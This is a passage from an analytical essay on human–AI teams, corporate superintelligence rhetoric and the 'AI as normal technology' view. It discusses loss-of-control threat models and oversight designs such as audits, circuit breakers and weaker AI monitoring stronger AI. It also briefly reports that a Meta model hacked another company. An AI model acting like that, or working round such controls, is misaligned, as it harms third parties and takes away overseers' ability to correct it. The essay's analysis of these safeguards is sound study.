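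Results varied widely between experiments. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the teams scored 0.27 below the better partner. In creative tasks, such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 above. The creative gain is based on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need insight with routine filling-in that AI does well, so the person and the AI can divide the work. In the decision experiments, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

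The relative ability of people and AI mattered more than the kind of task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, which makes the pattern easy to see. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the teams 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the teams 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its reasons, made no significant difference on average.

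The most worrying implication for the co-intelligence view is that if AI overtakes people at more tasks, more teams will be of the kind that does worse than its better partner alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) offered some comfort by noting that this loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same group has since built a meta-analysis that updates itself automatically, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026) again puts the teams ahead of people alone, by 0.53, and behind the better partner, by 0.35. The shortfall has clearly not gone away with generative AI, though the margins of error are too wide to say that it has grown since 2024.

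*AutoAnalysis* uses 1,955 measurements to compare human–AI teams with people alone, but only 171 to compare them with the better partner alone. Most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. Enthusiasts for human–AI teams can therefore cite many studies in which the teams succeed, but most of these studies don't show whether the people were needed.

There are two serious objections. The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers and reports that most of the experimenters never told participants whether their answers were right. Teams that were told did somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative. Someone who uses a program every day for a year and sees the results may do better still. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that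 a person or an AI cannot do alone, and a partnership may be most valuable for those tasks.

Having a person judge a machine's answer is also only one way to combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems, covering about 2,100 cases. Groups that mixed people and machines were more accurate than groups of either kind, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes, which cancel out. The cases were realistic written descriptions rather than patients, but the result shows that even a weaker partner can add something if its errors are different enough.

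### When checking helps

A little arithmetic shows why a person can improve a poor AI and spoil a good one. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. A human checker corrects a share *d* of its errors, and also spoils a share *f* of its correct answers by wrongly overruling them. The team is right when the AI was right and the checker left it alone, or when the AI was wrong and the checker put it right:

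team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Checking helps only if the errors corrected, (1 − a)d, outnumber the correct answers spoiled, af. Take a checker who corrects 40 per cent of errors and spoils 10 per cent of correct answers, and give that person 100 cases:

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 16 | 6 | 70 right |
| 80 right | 8 | 8 | 80 right |
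| 85 right | 6 | 8.5 | 82.5 right |
| 95 right | 2 | 9.5 | 87.5 right |

The checker is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, the checker has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, so checking lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than 80 per cent of the time. If this checker alone would be right 65 per cent of the time, the team in the third row scores 17.5 points higher than the person alone and 2.5 points lower than the AI alone. It meets one of Vaccaro and colleagues' standards and fails the other, much as the average team in their data did.

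The calculation treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they vary. In the bird experiment, the teams raised accuracy from the AI's 73 per cent to 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors, even if they spoiled none of its correct answers. In the hotel experiment, people spoiled at least 5 per cent of the correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Better checkers therefore raise the level of AI accuracy at which checking stops being worthwhile, but they have to keep improving as the AI does. With an AI that is right 99 times in 100, a person who corrects 40 per cent of errors must spoil no more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct answers to break even.

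The checker also need not review every case. Suppose the AI with 85 per cent accuracy can pick out 20 cases in 100 about which it is unsure, and is right on half of those and on 75 of the other 80. If the checker from the table reviews only the 20, correcting four errors and spoiling one correct answer, the team gets 88 right, whereas the same person reviewing all 100 would bring the total below the AI's 85. This works only if the AI's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors. *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment on three difficult tasks in which human–AI teams did no better than the AI alone, even on cases unlike those on which it was trained.

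A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women tested a form of selective review. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard. In the other, an AI program scored the mammograms for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's report on the trial (2026).

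Detecting more cancers may not help more patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to do harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that screening missed. These were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, since it involved real patients and compared the new arrangement with the one hospitals use. A health service can conclude from it that radiologists should have the program. But the trial had no group in which the program read the scans alone, so it did not test whether the radiologists are needed.

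### Losing the skill to check

A checker's skill also depends on practice, which AI can take away. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so some other change at the centres may explain part of the fall. If AI caused most of it, a few months were enough to affect doctors who had done the work for years.

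Loss of skill is a different problem from the complacency of IBM's bank analysts, who could presumably have judged the alerts if they had looked. A manager can tell complacent staff to look harder, but that won't help staff who can no longer judge what they see. As skill is lost, *d* falls, and nobody notices until the AI is wrong or unavailable.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, answer that people have always handed mental work to their tools, beginning with writing and numbers, and have usually reorganised their thinking rather than lost it. They blame any loss on "unstructured delegation", in which AI takes over judging evidence and nobody gives people a new role in return. Their paper is a position piece with no measurements of its own, but the distinction is useful, because it matters much less if an accountant forgets long division than if she can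 no longer tell when a balance sheet is wrong.

Beginners face a harder version of the problem. A senior radiologist learned to read scans before the program arrived, but a trainee may never read enough of them unaided to learn how. In his wizards essay, Mollick extends this point to every kind of expertise and asks how teachers can train people to verify work in fields they have not mastered, when AI keeps them from mastering those fields. Arnold uses AI for many things but would not let it read or first sort interview material and similar data, because a researcher has to know the data well before a machine can help with it.

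Individual restraint may not be enough. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, to model people deciding whether to check what an AI gives them. Checking takes each person time, while much of the benefit of reliable information goes to everybody else. Each person can therefore do well by delegating without checking, even though all of them would be better off if everyone checked. Hila proposes that institutions set verification standards that bind individuals. The model is not based on data, though the temptation it describes is familiar to people working to deadlines.

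### Choosing the goal

The checking formula describes work where someone has already asked the question and the answer is either right or wrong, but much work is not like that. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) no longer advises people to compete with AI at producing things, which he calls "a losing game". He names four advantages people still have, which are deep knowledge of one field, wide knowledge of many, taste, and agency (roughly, the initiative to decide what to do).

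Mollick (2026) gives an example involving taste in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Anthropic's newest model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it enjoyable. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of pages and tests. After he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also offered confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. The model corrected each fault within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Mollick was unsure whether this showed a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

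If it was the last, his contribution was to find out what he wanted by rejecting what he didn't, and no checker's score would reflect that. This is the strongest part of the case for co-intelligence, but it can be challenged. When Mollick asked another model for a film trailer for his book, it wrote the script, built the scenes and added an ominous tone he had not requested. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) had an AI make many versions of his charts, picked some, and improved others with remarks as vague as "make it better". People who give instructions like that still choose the goal, but they let the AI decide much of what it means.

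A person's contribution sometimes matters for reasons other than the quality of the work. Mollick drafted every chapter of *Co-Existence* himself, partly because he thinks AI writes long texts badly, but also because his readers expected to learn what he thinks. A better AI author would not meet that expectation. He was happy, however, to let an AI build the book's website.

### The human share in mathematics

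Mathematics makes it easier to isolate the human contribution, because the correctness of a proof depends less on taste and a computer can often check it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People contributed the problems, most of the mathematics on which the proofs build, and the decision to publish, but for most of the results they contributed nothing between the prompt and that decision. This was conjuring in Mollick's sense, and OpenAI posted nothing for roughly nine in ten of the problems.

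Much of the work left for people was checking. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Software can check those proofs almost without error, so no person has to follow each step, but someone must still confirm that the statement in code is the one mathematicians meant.

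Google DeepMind worked differently on two number theory papers it posted on 2 December. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital (2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* that a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. This is closer to what Licklider had in mind, with a specialist directing the search and machines doing most of the labour, although Licklider gave computers only a minor part in forming ideas.

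The two projects used different models on different problems, and OpenAI's long list includes some very difficult ones, so the comparison doesn't establish that only hard problems still need someone like Pagano to guide the AI. A successful proof also doesn't show whether his guidance was essential, saved a few days, or made no difference. To find out, DeepMind would have to give the same agents the same problem without him.

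## Superintelligence as a company goal, and the case against the rhetoric

Finding the best division of labour between mathematicians and machines is at most a secondary goal for the companies whose models wrote those proofs. OpenAI and Meta have both said in writing that they are building superintelligence, and both have made promises about who will benefit. Their critics reply that the companies already profit from using the word, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

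### From AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI started with a lower target. Its 2018 charter gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, AGI must automate work, so software that made every accountant twice as good but could not keep a set of books alone would not qualify.

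OpenAI declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, using the legal term for a trustee's duty to a beneficiary, and promised not to help anyone concentrate power unduly. Its most specific commitment was that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI named nobody outside the company to judge whether a rival met these conditions, so it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise.

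Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then raised the target. In a September 2024 blog post, he wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Three thousand days would end in December 2032. In January 2025, he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. By June, he was writing in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, quoted his remark that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company and noted that he was hardly disinterested.

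Much of *The Gentle Singularity* is meant to reassure the public. Altman argued that people quickly get used to each advance and start asking for the next. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he thought the most important thing about advanced AI might be its use in speeding up AI research. He described this loop, which Good had speculated about in 1965, as work already in progress.

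In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) spoke less of humanity and more of users. He described one future in which a few companies use and control superintelligence and another in which power is decentralised among people, and said OpenAI wanted to put general AI in as many hands as possible. He wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions but did not say which ones he meant by democratic processes. He could imagine OpenAI sometimes giving up some of its users' empowerment to protect against new dangers, and expected it to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. He did not repeat the promise to stop competing.

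Meta had addressed the individual user from the start. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a superintelligence that would know them deeply and help them reach their goals and be better friends to others. People would use it mainly through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with unnamed companies that wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". Zuckerberg was promising to pursue Engelbart's goal of augmenting people by building the machine Good described, which would surpass them. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" also tries to combine the two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "superintelligence". In *The Adolescence of Technology* he prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system that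 is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer.

### Zuckerberg's lawyers and Wang's warning

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a much longer version of his case. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he says that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than through automation. He also rejects a single benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He would instead give everybody a superintelligence, so that people and institutions keep one another in check. He reasons that courts would become less fair if only one litigant had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

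The example works because a court hears both sides and a judge decides between them. A disease released on purpose is different, because one attacker has to succeed only once while the defenders have to protect everybody. Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biological risk and would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge. The lawyers would also be unequal, because Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, which a richer litigant could presumably use to get a better argument.

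Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, sounded much less comfortable three months later. On 22 November he posted on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He doubted that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote. He wanted technology that would give all humans "greater agency and empowerment".

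A former speechwriter to President Obama and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly were both alarmed and wanted somebody to act. Wang replied that he had meant the path was not inevitable. He cited two examples of leadership, Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model for months and Zuckerberg's view that most computing power should go to serving customers rather than to self-improving AI.

Wang and Zuckerberg both want AI to empower individuals, but Zuckerberg's remedy does not address Wang's fear. Personal agents can check one another on people's behalf only if people control at least some of them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, distributing billions of copies makes the problem worse.

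### A story that suits its sellers

The fullest attack on this rhetoric is *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025 by James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. He argues that executives who warn of superintelligence while racing to build it cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". Earlier that year, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a promise so large and vague that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate costs of data centres by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway.

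The companies' own documents support the critics' argument about capital. Altman admits that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and justifies it by his belief in universal prosperity.

O'Sullivan's charge about regulation fits Zuckerberg better than Altman. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, recalls that Altman asked Congress for more regulation through a licensing scheme. But the scheme was to cover future systems and leave OpenAI's existing products alone, and O'Shaughnessy expected licences for training advanced systems to burden small firms and open-source developers most. A large company could easily accept such rules. Zuckerberg, by contrast, warns that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could hand the lead to foreign rivals. By Wang's account, Meta had itself delayed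 Muse for longer than that, so Zuckerberg seems to object more to someone else ordering a delay than to the delay itself.

As evidence of concentrated control, O'Sullivan cites the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them and Altman. Altman returned, and the directors who had opposed him resigned. The episode shows convincingly that investors and employees had more power than the board. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rhetoric, because they might have rescued a popular chief executive in the same way at a company that made no claims about superintelligence.

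A claim can suit the person who makes it and still be true. Firms that sell flood insurance gain from fear of floods, and rivers flood anyway. What the interest affects is how far a listener should trust the claim without other evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a chief executive who needs capital is 90 per cent likely to announce that it is near, whether or not it is, the listener learns nothing from the announcement. If the executive is only 60 per cent likely to announce it when it is not near, the announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the listener's estimate to about 27 per cent, so almost all of the case still has to come from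 other evidence.

AI Now extends its argument from boasts to warnings, saying that talk of catastrophe also makes AI systems look all-powerful and feeds the idea of an arms race with China, which helps the industry. That may well be right, and Wang's remark that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem" compared with the latest AI proof does sound like a boast. But if a company's optimism and its alarm both count as evidence for the theory, nothing the company could say would count against it. Outsiders can learn more from actions that go against a company's own interests, such as holding back a finished model, than from either kind of statement.

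### Still theoretical?

O'Sullivan contrasts the real suffering that present systems cause with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical". AI Now cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of AI in which 76 per cent of nearly five hundred researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who hold that large models cannot create anything, only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. In 2023, O'Shaughnessy credited AI's supposed discoveries to the scientists who recast old problems in a form AI could handle.

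O'Sullivan is still correct by Bostrom's definition, because no system is better than the best people in practically every field. Mollick had to tell one of the strongest models of November 2026 that a literature course ought to be enjoyable. The reasons for expecting the gap to stay wide have held up much less well. In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open for 167 years. Alpöge guided the model at first and then, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe". It is hard to define "remix" so that it covers such a proof but excludes most human mathematics.

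The survey has dated less because it covered only one method. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of the models of early 2025 would amount to AGI and still expect another approach to succeed. But calling a danger "theoretical" was never enough reason to dismiss it, since governments also prepare for epidemics that have not broken out.

### The competition for attention

O'Sullivan writes that while politicians discuss extinction, handheld devices direct Amazon's warehouse workers and time their breaks, badly paid moderators watch recordings of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them, and facial recognition identifies protesters. O'Shaughnessy had made a similar argument two years earlier and explained more precisely why such harms are neglected. Governments have limited time, money and political capital. Fear of superintelligence also turns AI into a security matter, which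 moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have no seat.

His best evidence is a set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any that existed at the time, so the companies largely avoided having to answer for the reliability of the products they were already selling. When members of Congress asked Altman about privacy and copyright, he dismissed the questions.

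Those are particular cases of companies benefiting from a focus on the future. The general claim, that concern about superintelligence reduces concern about other problems, depends on what legislators would have done without it. O'Shaughnessy himself writes that disputes about privacy and fairness in the use of data have gone on for decades, so lawmakers were failing to settle them long before superintelligence could have distracted them. Researchers can use surveys to test whether people who hear about extinction care less about bias, but not whether it leads a senator to drop a bill.

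O'Sullivan's chief American example is also doubtful. He cites President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which put its strictest duties on the developers of very large models, though he acknowledges that it also mentioned civil rights and labour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. The revocation removed the provisions on discrimination along with the duties for powerful models, so it set back both causes.

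They may also share remedies. O'Sullivan wants developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and suggests international limits on the most dangerous research. People who fear superintelligence ask for much the same. Present and future harms are also harder to separate than they were in 2023. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Zuckerberg published the essay days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. The hack was presumably a present harm to that company, but Meta had built the model in pursuit of superintelligence.

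### What the definition leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) describes her exchange with Yoshua Bengio, one of AI's most honoured researchers, who had been warning that people could lose control to "superhuman" AI. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She agreed that putting unreliable AI into infrastructure and defence is dangerous, but she thinks the label is unnecessary to that argument and devalues human agency by hiding what people care about in being human.

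OpenAI's charter is the clearest example of such a reduction, because "economically valuable work" excludes anything people do unpaid, such as comforting a frightened child. AI Now cites an even narrower definition from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI is AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This definition measures commercial success more than intelligence, since a mediocre model might reach the sum with enough customers, and a brilliant one might earn nothing if rivals gave theirs away.

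This objection is sound against OpenAI's definition but weaker against the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition has nothing to do with pay. In everyday use, people can also call a chess program superhuman at chess without thinking it is more than human. The danger doesn't depend on an inner life either, since a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. But Vallor's point is about what people should value, so no increase in AI capability could refute it.

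Meta's promises do cover life outside paid work, but they raise a different problem. Zuckerberg writes that each weekend his agent plans a recipe for him and his daughter to bake, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake. He presents this as freeing him for what he enjoys, but some parents would say that choosing the cake, and getting it slightly wrong, was part of what they enjoyed.

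### The only path

Altman's claim that the takeoff has started suggests to readers that there is little left to decide. O'Sullivan calls this the "manufacture of inevitability". He notes that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have placed human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is near enough to justify investment now and too far off for anyone to be held accountable for the forecast. Money and researchers then move toward the predicted future and away from the alternatives, which helps make the prediction come true. AI Now describes the industry's reasoning as the belief that if one company does not build AGI, another will.

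Even Wang agrees with part of this. He complained of "lazy thinking" among colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only remaining problem. O'Sullivan doubts that superintelligence is coming and Wang is sure that it can be built, but both believe people have a say in the matter. They can agree because "inevitable" combines a claim about engineering with a claim about politics. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that much more capable systems can be built, but they don't show that governments couldn't prevent or delay them, or that companies couldn't agree to wait.

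The political claim still has some force, because each company has a reason to go ahead if it believes its rivals will. Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". A single company can't escape this pressure just by recognizing that the rhetoric is misleading. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop and assist a safer rival was an attempt to escape it by agreement, and is evidence that the company did not then regard a race as unavoidable.

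O'Sullivan's alternatives include the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, which require data projects to answer to the communities whose data they use. He also mentions data trusts controlled by workers, and small models that use little power. Glen Weyl, in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette, described superintelligence as a collective system that regulates itself, like the living Earth in James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis. These examples show that AI has more than one possible use, but they do less to slow the race, because a community can govern its own data while a company elsewhere trains the next large model.

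### Useful to whom?

Some critics on the left think the effort to expose exaggeration is misdirected. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do, or soon will do, something it can't. They accept that there is plenty of it, but calling a product hype is a judgement about whether it works, and they would rather ask what it is for and whom it serves.

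Their argument, published in Liberal Currents, rests on cases in which a poor product serves its buyer well. The US State Department has used AI to search social media for foreigners whose visas it might cancel. The software will flag some people by mistake. Blix and Glimmer argue that these errors help if the aim is to frighten people out of speaking, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Similarly, an employer who can plausibly threaten to replace a paralegal with AI can pay less, even if the AI would do the job somewhat worse, just as cheap furniture drove out better, more expensive furniture.

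This argument holds up better against the progress of 2026 than the other critics' arguments do, because it would hold whether AI turned out weak or strong. Blix and Glimmer weaken it by insisting that models can never tell true statements from false ones. Their argument doesn't need that claim, which is hard to reconcile with computer-checked proofs. Their economic reasoning is also too hasty. A tool that replaces workers tends to lower their wages, but one that makes workers more productive can raise their wages, and the consultants who developed products with GPT-4 were clearly more productive. Researchers would have to measure which effect is larger in a given trade.

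Their question of whom AI serves is awkward for co-intelligence too. They imagine a licensed therapist who has to supervise ten chat windows at once. This arrangement meets the definition of a human–AI team, because a person remains in the loop, contributes to the result and could correct the machine, but it is hard to see what the therapist or the patients gain from it. Altman and Zuckerberg would answer that AI serves everyone, meaning that everyone may use it, but their companies would still own most of the machines and set the terms.

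### What investors heard

Meta's promises to its users were also aimed at its shareholders. Zuckerberg published the 2025 letter shortly before the company's second-quarter results, as TechSpot noted, and gave few product details. In January 2026 he told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". Lichtenberg reports that Meta then raised the low end of its spending forecast for the year at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (2026), Hendrix observes that investment on the industry's present scale both requires hype and causes more of it.

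AI shares fell sharply that autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 per cent and ended about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web (2026) in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. The index lost the last of its gains for 2026 in the same week that Wang declared superintelligence to be arriving. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the November fall to worries about financing, the return on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. These explanations are partly guesswork, since sellers don't have to give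 a reason, but none of the worries is about whether the models work.

The fall does count against O'Sullivan's suggestion that ordinary business measures might stop mattering for a company that was building humanity's last invention. By November investors were asking when the money would come back.

A company's share price is almost no guide to the capability of its AI, because a share is a claim on profits. Suppose investors give a company an even chance of building a system that would earn $200 billion, and otherwise expect it to earn nothing. Leaving aside interest and the cost of building the system, the company is worth $100 billion. If it succeeds but competitors match the system within months, and the profit shrinks to $50 billion, the shares lose half their value even though the technology works. Zuckerberg himself says that rivals copy innovations in AI within months, so the example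 is plausible.

A rise in the share price would be equally hard to interpret, since cheaper borrowing or a friendlier government could cause one without any change in the models. Investors also can't price the outcome Wang fears, because shareholders couldn't rely on receiving dividends from a company that had lost control of a superintelligence.

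## How "AI as normal technology" reorders safety priorities

Governments and safety researchers have to decide how much effort to put into preventing a loss of control over AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think more familiar harms deserve most of that effort. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, offers an alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean that AI's effects will be minor.

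### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion follow as people use the products and reorganise their work around them. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms in general to take up the tool.

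The later stages can be very slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Self-driving cars improved in much the same way as AlphaZero, by using each advance to collect better data for the next. But the cars took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because they had to be safe on real roads at every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

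Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that regulators should concentrate on how people use AI, since most of its harms and benefits come from use, and that regulators will usually have time to learn. This argument is more convincing for AI use by hospitals than by criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on a separate claim that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

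### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they deny that this alone makes it dangerous. They think the danger depends on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they argue that a future AI should be compared with people who also have AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction.

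In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. AI would first turn its capability into power, then use that power against human interests. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. They would give an AI system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

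Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people with AI is hard to reconcile with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person to an AI that outperforms them tends to worsen the results. They concede this for chess and attribute it to the machine's speed, but speed can't explain the same result in detecting fake hotel reviews. The finding doesn't undermine their argument about power, because a person who adds nothing to an AI's answer can still decide whether to act on it and which systems the AI may access.

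### Controlling AI for a living

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, including monitoring it and specifying exactly what it should do. They compare this with factories, where people once did most of the physical work and now largely program, monitor and repair machines.

*AI as Normal Technology* opposes requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes, because that would waste most of the benefit of automation. Either the person would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. The paper prefers audits, monitoring that calls for help when something looks wrong, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* reaches a similar view of safety from the philosophy of perception. It recommends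 layers of safeguards around a model, because builders cannot hand their responsibility to the model. Its premise that AI cannot generate genuinely new conceptual relations looks doubtful after the mathematics of 2026, but the safeguards don't depend on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which lacked its reputation for caution. Their counterexample is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and regulators were slow to act. The cases differ because people can see who caused a car crash, while researchers still argue about what social media has done to its users. An AI agent that gives thousands of people slightly bad financial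 advice would be more like social media, so markets alone would probably not correct it.

### Resilience or restriction

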